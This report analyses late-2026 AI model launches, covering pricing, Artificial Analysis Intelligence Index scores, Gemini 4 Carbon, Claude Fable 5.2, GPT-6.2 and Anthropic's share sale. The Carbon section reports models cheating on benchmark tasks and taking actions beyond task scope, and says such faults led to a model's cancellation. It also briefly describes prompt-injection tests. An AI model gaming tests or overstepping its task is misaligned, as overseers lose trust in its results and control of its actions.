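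OpenAI presents Terra as a technical gain, calling it "fast, efficient" and placing it in a series of advances in ability per dollar. In *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*, Schenck (2026) similarly treated the release as progress in efficiency, which can be as impressive as a more capable model. There is good evidence that customers got more for their money. OpenAI calculated that Terra was about nine times cheaper per task than Opus 5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis's figures, from different tests, give a ratio of 10.5.

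OpenAI attributes the ninefold difference in cost to Terra's using less than a third as many tokens as Opus 5.5 and to each token costing a quarter as much. Using fewer tokens makes a job cheaper, but it does not explain the lower price per token. To charge less for each token, OpenAI must either spend less on computing it or accept a smaller margin. OpenAI has not published what it spends to produce a token, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from each.

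The best evidence for competition is how closely the prices match. GPT-6.1 Sol launched on September 29 at $2/$10, with cached input at $0.10. Eight days later, Anthropic lowered the cached rate for Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10, which made the two models' prices identical. Google's introductory rates for Argon and Carbon also matched, including the cached rate. Four models from three companies are very unlikely to cost exactly the same to run, so the companies probably considered their rivals' prices when setting their own.

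Google's introductory discount on Carbon looks like an ordinary attempt to win developers before they settled on another company's model. If Carbon had become cheaper to run, Google would have had no reason to schedule a doubling of its price. LeMagIT likewise saw Terra as part of an "aggressive" pricing strategy, although that describes OpenAI's behavior and isn't evidence about its costs.

Still, "war" is too strong. Matching a rival's price is milder than undercutting it, and prices at the top of the range had gone up. GPT-6 Astra launched at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that its $10/$50 price matched Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and called Astra "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". OpenAI evidently did not think it had to be cheaper than Anthropic to sell its best model. The cuts came mostly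 in the middle of the range, where customers run large volumes of routine work and small price differences add up.

Terra belongs to that middle market. Aleinikov compares it with Sonnet 5.5, which scored eight points higher on version 4 of the Index but cost $5.46 per task, almost 14 times as much. Sonnet's token prices are only double Terra's, so the remaining factor of nearly seven came from its higher token use. Terra also competes with OpenAI's more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol and could take some of its revenue.

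Google's nearest equivalent was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 41 on version 4, compared with Terra's 48. Google charges $0.75/$3.75 for it until the end of December and $1.50/$7.50 after that. Terra's price falls between the two, so Gemini 3.8 Flash is cheaper only until the discount ends.

Carbon's rivals were Opus 5.5 and Astra, the two models that scored closest to it on version 5. Carbon's standard token price was about the same as Opus 5.5's, and its cost per task was between those of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Terra's lower price put little direct pressure on Carbon, because a customer content with Terra would have paid four times as much per task for Carbon, even at Google's introductory rate.

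## October 27 and 28: Gemini 4 Carbon passes Claude Opus 5.5 by one point

The day after OpenAI released Terra, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 of its Intelligence Index with version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 had led version 4 since September 22. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* ranks it first of 212 models on the last edition of that version, with a score of 58. Opus 5.5 was also first when version 5 began, with the same score. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, and Carbon scored 59.

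Google's own position changed much more than the one-point lead suggests, because its best score on version 5 had been 50 the day before.

### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

In early September, Artificial Analysis wrote that it had been building parts of version 5 for months. The finished version added two tests, revised three, kept four and dropped three. It came out the same day Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, one of the two new tests, so Cognition's schedule may have influenced the date.

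Artificial Analysis sorts the nine tests into four categories, each worth 25% of the total.

| Category | Test | Weight | Content | Leader on October 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 tasks from long office projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1812 Elo |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 workflows across business software | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 tasks based on long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
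| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 changes to real software projects | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Coding | Terminal Bench 4 | 10% | 66 command-line tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 research tasks on a command line | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 research-level physics problems | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 factual questions | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
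| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 very hard exam questions | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Two of these scores are not percentages. AA-Briefcase uses Elo, a rating system in which a model gains points when judges prefer its work to another model's. To include the rating in the Index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. About 133 Elo points are worth one point on the Index. AA-Omniscience is scored as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

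The firm says 60% of the Index now depends on private tests or held-out answers. The weights of AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience add up to 60%. Anyone can download the questions for the other four tests, so a company might train its model on them, even by accident.

Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on the new version, and Argon came sixth. The new tests and weights had shifted the scores:

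| Model | Version 4 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 53 | 50 | −3 |

Google took first place a day after the rules changed, but Argon's result is evidence that the new rules did not favor Google. Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra on version 4 but seven points behind it on version 5. The new tests could still have suited Carbon in particular. Artificial Analysis announced Carbon's result only on version 5, so there is no older score to compare.

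### Google's announcement

Google published its announcement at 17:00 UTC on October 28. In it, Kavukcuoglu presented Carbon as a model for cybersecurity and for "long horizon" work, meaning tasks that take many steps over hours or days. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google's teams had seen it spend days investigating and fixing bugs in large codebases.

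Google reported results on three outside security tests. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find real vulnerabilities, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether it can establish that an attacker could exploit one. It scored 71.0% on CWE-bench, which tests repairs. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* that the SEC-bench Pro score easily beat the previous record.

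Google ran all three tests without the guardrails that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The scores therefore measure what the model can do, and customers whose requests trigger the guardrails may get weaker results. The result on ExploitGym, a test of attacking skill, also helps explain the restricted release.

Some of the other claims are hard to assess. Google's Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better than "another lab's large frontier model" at writing high-quality patches. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google did not name the other lab. The comparison could be with a current rival or a much weaker model. Google also said Carbon was more than twice as successful as Argon at writing secure code, on tests that Google designed and ran.

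Google gave unusual prominence to the model's conduct. During coding work with Google's teams, alerts about serious misalignment, meaning behavior that its developers did not intend, fell by almost 80% compared with Argon. Actions beyond the scope of the task fell by 26%. On Terminal Bench 4, Carbon tried to cheat on 0.4% of the tasks and never succeeded. Similar faults had led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra a month earlier. Without Argon's original rate, nobody outside Google can tell how common out-of-scope actions remained.

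Carbon also resisted every attack in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Only 0.7% of the attacks had succeeded against Argon.

Kavukcuoglu wrote that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, but Artificial Analysis found that Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 11%, up from 4% for Argon. (Argon's 15% in September came from an earlier edition of the test with different questions.) Out of 100 questions, Carbon would give about five wrong answers and Argon about two. Google's claim and this result seem to conflict, but they can both be true, because Google measured claims the model made during its work, whereas AA-Omniscience asks short factual questions with no documents to consult. A model could become more careful when it has evidence and also more willing to guess from memory.

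Deutscher reported on October 28 that access through the Fairwind Program would begin later that week, so even the first cyber defenders may not have had the model on the day Google announced it. Developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait until Google had gathered feedback and refined the safeguards. TrustList found no public API for Carbon on October 29.

### Where Carbon led and where it trailed

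Carbon came first on four of the nine tests in the Index, and those four carry 45% of the weight. It replaced Opus 5.5 as the leader on HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, and Argon on AutomationBench-AA. The other five tests still had five different leaders, and Opus 5.5 led only FrontierCode.

Gemini 4 Carbon led four tests and Claude Opus 5.5 led one, but only one point separated them on the Index. The Index averages scores and gives no bonus for coming first, so a model that finishes a close second on many tests can do as well as one that wins several and falls behind on the rest.

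Carbon did better on the tests with public questions. It led tests worth 25 of the 40 percentage points that depend on public questions, and 20 of the 60 that depend on private ones. This is the pattern one would expect if a company had trained its model on published questions. It is weak evidence, however, because there are only nine tests and the two groups cover different subjects. Carbon also did very well on AA-Omniscience, whose questions are private.

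Opus 5.5 still led in coding. Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index tests a model together with the software programmers use to work with it. Opus 5.5 scored 62 with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Carbon scored 59 with Google's Antigravity CLI. On one component, an older edition of FrontierCode, Opus 5.5 scored 56% and Carbon 51%. Some of the difference could come from the programs rather than the models, but this hardly matters to a developer choosing between the two products, who would use the model and program together.

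The firm noted that Google had done poorly in this area in the past, which makes second place a considerable improvement. Google's own results also showed Carbon behind its rivals on some practical work. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% on FrontierSWE 2, a software engineering test, and Carbon scored 61.2%. Opus 5.5 led on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

Carbon was further behind on AA-Briefcase:

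| Model | AA-Briefcase (Elo) | Lead over Carbon, in Index points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1678 | 0.5 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 1659 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 1638 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1609 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1483 | −0.9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 46 on the Index, 13 points below Carbon, yet judges rated its office work higher than Carbon's. A company choosing a model for long reports and spreadsheets would therefore learn more from this test than from the overall ranking. Carbon did improve on presentation, Argon's main weakness. Its rating for the professional look of its documents rose by 293 points, while its rating for the quality of its analysis rose by 120.

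### How the knowledge test decided first place

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the Index, and the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, counts for another 5%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 50% for Opus 5.5.

Carbon: 5% × (100 − 11) = 4.45 Index points

Opus 5.5: 5% × (100 − 50) = 2.50 Index points

Difference: 1.95 Index points

This is almost twice Carbon's lead of one point. But Opus 5.5 won some of it back on accuracy. Its accuracy follows from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate. If *A* is the percentage of correct answers, then half of the remaining questions received wrong answers, so:

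*A* − 0.5 × (100 − *A*) = 48

*A* = 98 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 65

Carbon's accuracy was 58%. The two models would therefore do roughly as follows on 100 questions:

| Result | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 | 65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Declined or only partly answered | 37 | 17 |

Artificial Analysis described Carbon as leading in knowledge, which is true of the net score. Opus 5.5 answered about seven more questions in every 100 correctly, but Carbon scored higher because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

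Opus 5.5 led by about 0.7 Index points on accuracy, which reduces Carbon's net lead on the whole test to about 1.2 points, still more than its published overall lead. On the other eight tests combined, the two models were about level, with Opus 5.5 perhaps slightly ahead.

The order at the top therefore depended on how heavily the firm chose to penalize guessing:

| How the 15% for AA-Omniscience counts | Approximate result |
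|---|---|
| 10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination (the actual rule) | Carbon leads by 1 point |
| All 15% on the net score | Carbon leads by 0.7 |
| All 15% on accuracy | Opus 5.5 leads by 1.3 |

The last result holds even if rounding understated Carbon's lead. Given the published scores, Carbon's true lead was at most two points, and counting accuracy alone would have moved the comparison about 2.3 points toward Opus 5.5.

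Penalizing wrong answers is reasonable when users may act on them, but a model that refused every question would get a perfect non-hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis limits this problem by giving accuracy twice the weight, so such a model would gain five Index points for never hallucinating and lose all ten available for accuracy.

Hallucinations were only one of many differences large enough to affect the order when the lead was one point. Carbon also placed first on Terminal-Bench-Science, so it scored at least as high as GPT-6 Astra's 63%, while Opus 5.5 scored 59%. That gave Carbon roughly another 0.6 points, which Opus 5.5 made up elsewhere, including on FrontierCode.

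The calculation implies that Opus 5.5 could have tied Gemini 4 Carbon by cutting its hallucination rate from 50% to 30% while giving just as many correct answers. The model would have had to decline more often when it didn't know the answer, without needing to improve at coding or science.

### Rounding, effort settings and chance

Because of rounding, Carbon's true lead could be up to a point larger or smaller than reported, and Artificial Analysis's announcement gives no margin of error. The firm's methodology describes confidence intervals for GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but it removed that test from the Index in version 5.

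The number of questions on each test gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If Terminal-Bench-Science had contained a different set of 70 similar tasks, a score of 63% would typically move by roughly 5.8 percentage points. The test counts for 15% of the Index, so the total would move by about 0.9 points. A different set of 40 similar physics problems in CritPt would typically move the total by about 0.8 points for a model that scores around 60% on that test.

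These figures overstate the uncertainty in a direct comparison, because both models attempt the same tasks and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. The firm also runs the science and coding tests several times and averages the results, which removes some of the luck. It runs AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond only once. This matters little for the tests with hundreds or thousands of questions but more for AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks. Even after these allowances, chance could easily account for a one-point gap.

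Carbon ran at high effort and Opus 5.5 at max, but output length is a better guide to how much the models reasoned than these labels are. Carbon used 29% fewer output tokens per task than Opus 5.5, so it reached its score with less written reasoning. More effort also doesn't always help. GPT-6 Astra got its winning score on the physics test at high effort, although the firm used max for Astra's overall score.

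Scores can also change after publication. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Carbon at 60 on the Index three weeks later, a change as large as its original lead. On coding agents, the same article lists Carbon at 55 and Opus 5.5 at 58, both lower than in October but still three points apart. Raschka (2026), who adds Index scores to an online gallery of model designs, records the date of each score for this reason. Raschka also warns against rebuilding the official total from the separate test results. Artificial Analysis fixes a model's AA-Briefcase rating in the Index when it adds the model, but the rating on the model's own page may change later. This does not affect the calculation for AA-Omniscience, which uses only that test's scores and its fixed weights.

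An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks AA-Omniscience. Neither Google's nor Anthropic's models therefore graded the test that separated Carbon from Opus 5.5.

### Early access for Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis published Carbon's results on the day Google announced the model, when the public could not use it. It did not explain how it got access, but this must have come from Google, directly or through a partner, because nobody else could offer the model.

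Google very probably gave Artificial Analysis access to Carbon before the announcement. Based on the test sizes and repeats in its methodology, the Index requires about 6,400 separate attempts at tasks and questions. Some are short factual questions, but the agentic tests allow hundreds of steps per task, and Artificial Analysis later estimated that Carbon took an average of about 36 minutes per task. Deutscher was already reporting the score six and a half hours after Google's post. The firm can run many tasks at once, but running the tests, grading them and writing up the results in that time would still have been very difficult.

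If the firm did start earlier, it may have known how well Carbon was doing when it named Opus 5.5 the leader of version 5 on October 27. Companies commonly ask testers to keep a model secret until its launch, so this would not have been improper. But Opus 5.5's one day in first place would then have been due more to the publication schedule than to any event in the competition.

Deutscher wrote that Google itself had tested Carbon on the new Index. Google is unlikely to have produced the full score, because several of the tests are private. It may have quoted the firm's result.

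Early access gives a company some influence over its coverage, since it can decide which testers see the model and when. Google had done the same with Argon, whose scores Artificial Analysis also published while the model was in restricted release. There is no sign that early access made the results more favorable in either case. Artificial Analysis wrote that Carbon was not leading in coding or knowledge work, and its charts used Google's full prices instead of the launch discount. Ordinary developers could not check the score until November 10, which was a more practical problem.

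### The lead over Opus 5.5 and the gain over Argon

Carbon's first place changed very little for anyone choosing a model on October 28, because most people could not use it yet. Opus 5.5 was still the highest-scoring model they could buy, and Google's best available model was still Argon, eight points behind Opus 5.5. When Carbon reached ordinary customers, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) called its October results "then-industry leading", which implies that newer models had already overtaken it.

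Carbon's nine-point gain over Argon is much harder to dismiss than its one-point lead over Opus 5.5. Both Google models were scored on version 5, so a change of tests can't explain the gain. Rounding could shift it by up to a point either way, and chance might account for a point or two, but neither comes close to explaining all of it. Customers also paid almost nothing extra for the improvement, because the two models had the same token prices and nearly the same cost per task.

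Carbon guessed more than Argon did, and the resulting hallucinations lowered its total by 0.35 points, while its better accuracy added one point. AA-Briefcase added another 0.9. The remaining gain of roughly 7.4 points came from the other seven tests, which make up 70% of the Index, so Carbon must have improved on them by a weighted average of more than ten percentage points. A company cannot easily get a gain that broad by preparing its model for one or two tests.

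The size of the nine-point improvement is more certain than how long Google took to achieve it. Google announced Argon and Carbon 28 days apart, but it probably worked on them at the same time and may have begun Carbon long before Argon was ready.

Kavukcuoglu wrote that Carbon showed "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward". Carbon scored nine points higher on this Index than Google's previous best and one point higher than the previous overall best, so most of Google's progress was catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

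## November 2026: the next round of launches

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, twelve days after Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 scored 65, five points more than Carbon. Ordinary customers could not use Carbon until the next day. The following week, OpenAI and Google released models that also scored higher than Carbon, and by November 18 Carbon was fourth.

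| Date | Launch | Index score | Carbon's rank afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon, restricted release | 59 | 1st |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 2nd |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon, general release | 60 after regrading | 2nd |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3rd |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 4th |

### How long Carbon was first

*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) dates Fable 5.2 to November 9, and a copy of Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* saved that day shows the score of 65. Carbon therefore led for 12 days and lost the lead the day before its general release, so it was never the top-ranked model while the public could use it.

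The conclusion barely changes without the saved copy. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) quoted the score at 18:10 UTC on November 11, and Google had opened Carbon to the public at 16:00 UTC the day before. Carbon could therefore have been both in first place and open to the public for at most about 26 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 led for 36 days from September 22, and customers could buy it throughout.

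Carbon's own score rose from 59 to 60 during these weeks, probably because of a change in grading. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists one change between version 5.0 and version 5.0.1, which came out in November. The grading of CritPt, the physics test, had been made more robust, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model.

The change in marking need not have been large. Each model attempts the 40 physics problems five times, and the test counts for 10% of the Index, so each of the 200 attempts is worth 0.05 points. To add a full point, the new grading would have had to accept 20 more of Carbon's attempts, but if Carbon's unrounded score had been 59.4, two more would have been enough to round it up to 60.

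Opus 5.5 also rose from 58 to 59, while GPT-6 Astra stayed at 57. Carbon was still one point ahead of Opus 5.5, so the regrading did not change the October result. The page for Fable 5.2 already uses version 5.0.1, so its score of 65 can be fairly compared with Carbon's 60.

### Claude Fable 5.2: a lower token price and a higher bill

Fable 5.2 costs $8/$40, 20% less than Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it "considerably cheaper" and noted Anthropic's statement that it produces output up to 30% faster. Customers can also pay double, $16/$80, to run it 2.5 times as fast.

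It is cheaper per token, but the Index tasks cost far more to complete. Artificial Analysis measured $26.54 per task at max effort, compared with $13.04 for Fable 5.1 in October. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same 98% discount on cached input for the older model, so all the main token prices fell by a fifth. For the bill to double anyway, Fable 5.2 must have used about two and a half times as many tokens:

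$26.54 ÷ ($13.04 × 0.8) ≈ 2.5

It was the most expensive to run of the 73 models in its price class. An average task took 44 minutes, compared with a median of about 13, and the model took almost four minutes to start answering. It scored five points higher than Carbon but cost 3.4 times as much per task, or 6.8 times as much during Google's introductory discount.

O'Shei concluded from these figures that Fable 5.2 suits work that can run unattended, such as checking software offline or reviewing legal documents overnight. Mowshowitz thought Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Both judgments fit the data. Fable 5.2 scored six points higher than Opus 5.5, a much wider gap than the one between Carbon and Opus 5.5, but many everyday tasks are too easy to reveal the difference.

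### Carbon's general release

On November 10, Google made Carbon available through the API in Google AI Studio and in its Gemini products for businesses. Among consumers, only AI Ultra subscribers were getting it, in the Gemini app, Google Search's AI Mode and Antigravity, Google's software for working with AI agents. The introductory price stayed at $2/$10, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (2026).

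Google also previewed a feature called /swarm, which runs a team of agents on a long task. Google suggested that customers use Carbon for the parts that need deep reasoning, checking and auditing, with faster and lighter models working in parallel.

It is less clear how the safeguards had changed. Google had said in October that it would refine them before opening the model to everyone. On the day of the general release, Newzroom dot Africa found the rules for security work still unclear, especially where the same request could help an attacker or a defender. It also asked where the model would run and what delays and data charges African customers should expect.

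The first reports from users were favorable, but most came from Google or its partners:

- Google's internal system for finding and repairing flaws, Project Fortify, reached 100% recall in scanning with Carbon, meaning that it missed none of the known flaws in Google's own test. Its precision in sorting the results was 95%, so about one in 20 of the problems it accepted was a false alarm.
- Google Cloud's vulnerability researchers used Carbon to show that attackers could exploit two bugs, and then reclassified both as critical.
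- Teams in a program run by the security company Wiz found previously unknown vulnerabilities in under two hours.
- Axiom Bio, which predicts whether drugs will be toxic, said it was moving its production analyses to Carbon and Argon.

Google's release notes, as Releasebot reproduces them, also describe a hobbyist who used Carbon to turn scattered public records into 14 interactive tools. These examples show that Carbon could do useful work, but they don't show how often it failed, because Google had little reason to publicize failures.

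Google also said Carbon ranked first on three outside tests, CursorBench 4.0, Perplexity's WANDR and Zapier's AutomationBench, at less than half the cost per task of the next best model from another company. If Google calculated those costs at the introductory price, much of the cost advantage would disappear when the price doubled in December.

Carbon came second on a fourth test, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, at less than a sixth of the leader's cost. Newzroom dot Africa described all four tests as independent, but Google DeepMind created this one and launched it with Artificial Analysis on the day of Carbon's general release. Carbon's second place is not suspicious, but it should count for less than a result on a test that Google had no part in designing.

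Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) still called Carbon "our strongest model", but eight days later that was no longer true on the Index.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026) gives that as the local date, though it was published on the morning of November 18 in Beijing. Both models were available immediately in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first new flagship since it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier.

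OpenAI's new Astra model came second on the Intelligence Index with a score of 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI charges $8/$40 for it, the same price Anthropic had set for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. The price of cached input fell further, from $1.00 to $0.40.

By OpenAI's account, Astra was also much cheaper to run than Fable 5.2. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at about 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional tasks that OpenAI had used for Terra. The two models have the same input and output prices, so the cost difference must come mainly from Astra using fewer tokens. OpenAI noted that Fable's score leaves out nine tasks on which a backup model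 had stepped in, so the two scores do not cover quite the same work.

Independent testers also disagreed about which model was best. Earlier in the month, SemiAnalysis had introduced its own benchmark, GDPx, with 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects AI to matter most, including chip design, finance, biology and cybersecurity. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on November 26 but found it bad at software engineering. It described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Each field has an average of about 19 tasks, so the results for any single field are less reliable than the overall ranking.

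Artificial Analysis found a similar but milder weakness. On its Coding Agent Index, Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra, and Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol dropped 14 points on one component because it was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts from its answers. OpenAI's own figures were more favorable, with Sol coming within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at a fifth of the cost.

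Sol may have mattered more than Astra to most customers. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, and its token price stayed at $2/$10. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Sol "our go-to model for everyday work", almost the same words OpenAI had used for Terra in the summer.

### Gemini 4 Neon

Google released Gemini 4 Neon the day after GPT-6.2 came out. Artificial Analysis called Neon the company's fourth model in seven weeks. The other three were Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Neon came 49 days after Argon's announcement on September 30 and just over five weeks after Argon's general release.

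Google launched Neon without the 13-day stage that had delayed public access to both Argon and Carbon. Developers could use Neon through the API at launch. Google also offered it to subscribers on the Ultra plan and the cheaper Pro plan.

The best score, 61, came at a new effort setting called xhigh, which sits above high. The trade-off between Neon and Carbon depends heavily on this setting and on Google's discount:

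| Model and effort | Index score | Token price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $3/$15 | $6.44 |
| Neon (high) | 60 | $3/$15 | less than $3.88 |
| Carbon (high), standard price | 60 | $4/$20 | $7.76 |
| Carbon (high), introductory price | 60 | $2/$10 | $3.88 |

Neon at xhigh cost 17% less per task than Carbon at its standard price. It used about 15% more output tokens, but its lower token price more than offset this. Until Carbon's discount ended on November 30, however, Neon cost 66% more per task than Carbon.

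Neon is a better deal at the high setting, where it matched Carbon's score for less than half of Carbon's standard cost and for less than Carbon's discounted cost. Neon also produced output almost twice as fast. At xhigh, Neon took about 21 minutes for an average task, while Carbon took 36.

Most of Neon's one-point lead over Carbon probably came from office work. Its AA-Briefcase rating at xhigh was 1700, 91 higher than Carbon's in October, a difference worth about 0.7 points on the Index. It also had the highest rating of any model for how professional its documents looked, previously a weak point for Google. On the Coding Agent Index it scored 59, one point more than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, at roughly half their cost per task. Kan and colleagues agreed that Neon was an impressive improvement but considered it overrated.

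On GDP.pdf, the test based on long documents, Neon scored lower at the xhigh setting (28.0%) than at high (33.4%). A customer who chose the highest setting for this kind of work would have paid more for worse results.

### The cost of frequent replacement

Eight days after Carbon's general release, Google began selling a cheaper model that matched its score. OpenAI had made a similarly quick change in September, when it replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week. These releases gave better or cheaper models to customers, who then had to decide each time whether to switch.

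Switching models takes work because a higher average score does not guarantee better results on a particular task. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher than GPT-6 Sol on the Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Sol then lost three points on that index, even though its overall Intelligence Index score rose and its price stayed the same. A software team that upgraded without running its own tests might have gotten a worse assistant.

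Businesses also have to answer the same practical questions for each new model. The kind of business Newzroom dot Africa had in mind would need to check where Neon runs and how quickly it responds, even if it had just checked Carbon. An organization that must approve every new supplier or model could easily take more than eight days to approve one.

O'Shei suggests that developers stop looking for one best model and instead send each task to a cheap, fast model first, calling an expensive one only when the cheap one fails. This makes a new launch less disruptive, because a developer can replace one model and leave the rest of the system alone. It also requires a reliable way to recognize failure, which is hard when a wrong answer looks convincing. Mowshowitz says individuals who stay within their plan's usage limits can use either Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 day to day.

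Kan and colleagues observed that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. For such work, customers can ignore a new top-ranked model until a cheaper one matches it. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at a lower price in about ten weeks.

Whether an upgrade pays for itself depends mostly on how many tasks a company runs. Suppose a company would spend $5,000 of staff time testing Neon before replacing Carbon with it. Compared with Carbon at its standard price, Neon at high effort saves at least $3.88 on a task like those in the Index, so the company would recover the $5,000 after about 1,300 tasks. That would take 13 days at 100 tasks a day, but more than eight months at five a day. At November's pace, Google would have replaced Neon long before those eight months were over.

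## Anthropic's share sale, from the filing to the first weeks of trading

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, the day OpenAI released Terra. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, reported the filing at 9:13 a.m. New York time, and Google announced Carbon about 52 hours later. When Claude Opus 5.5 lost first place by one point, investors had had the roughly 300-page prospectus for two days, and Anthropic had not yet proposed a price.

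On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the United States, a company must register its shares with the SEC before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The SEC reviews draft registrations in private, so outsiders knew that a sale was likely but could not read Anthropic's draft.

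| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft |
| October 26 | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly, without a price |
| October 28 | Google announces Carbon |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds its third-quarter results |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 10 | Anthropic sets a price range and starts its roadshow; Google opens Carbon to the public |
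| November 18 | The SEC declares the registration effective; Anthropic sets the final price |
| November 19 | Trading begins on the Nasdaq exchange |

Anthropic's timetable for the share sale predated Carbon, and the company kept to it after the launch. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post of October 3, gave the week of November 9 as the earliest start for formal marketing, with a price before Thanksgiving. The news site Parameter noted that a company that first files confidentially must publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of presentations to investors. Anthropic published its filing exactly 15 days before the roadshow began.

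### What a prospectus contains

A prospectus must describe the company's business, main risks, accounts, managers and their pay, largest shareholders and plans for the money it raises. The company must also publish its important contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attached 33 exhibits but blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. SEC rules allow this for confidential terms that are not material to investors.

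Buyers can sue if a prospectus contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. Companies therefore tend to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list takes up about 94 pages.

Anthropic first published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a draft, warning on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". By law, a registration takes effect automatically after 20 days, but Anthropic included the standard clause that prevents this, which gave it time to make amendments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts. Anthropic's updated the accounts but still left the price blank.

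### How Anthropic could answer a rival's launch

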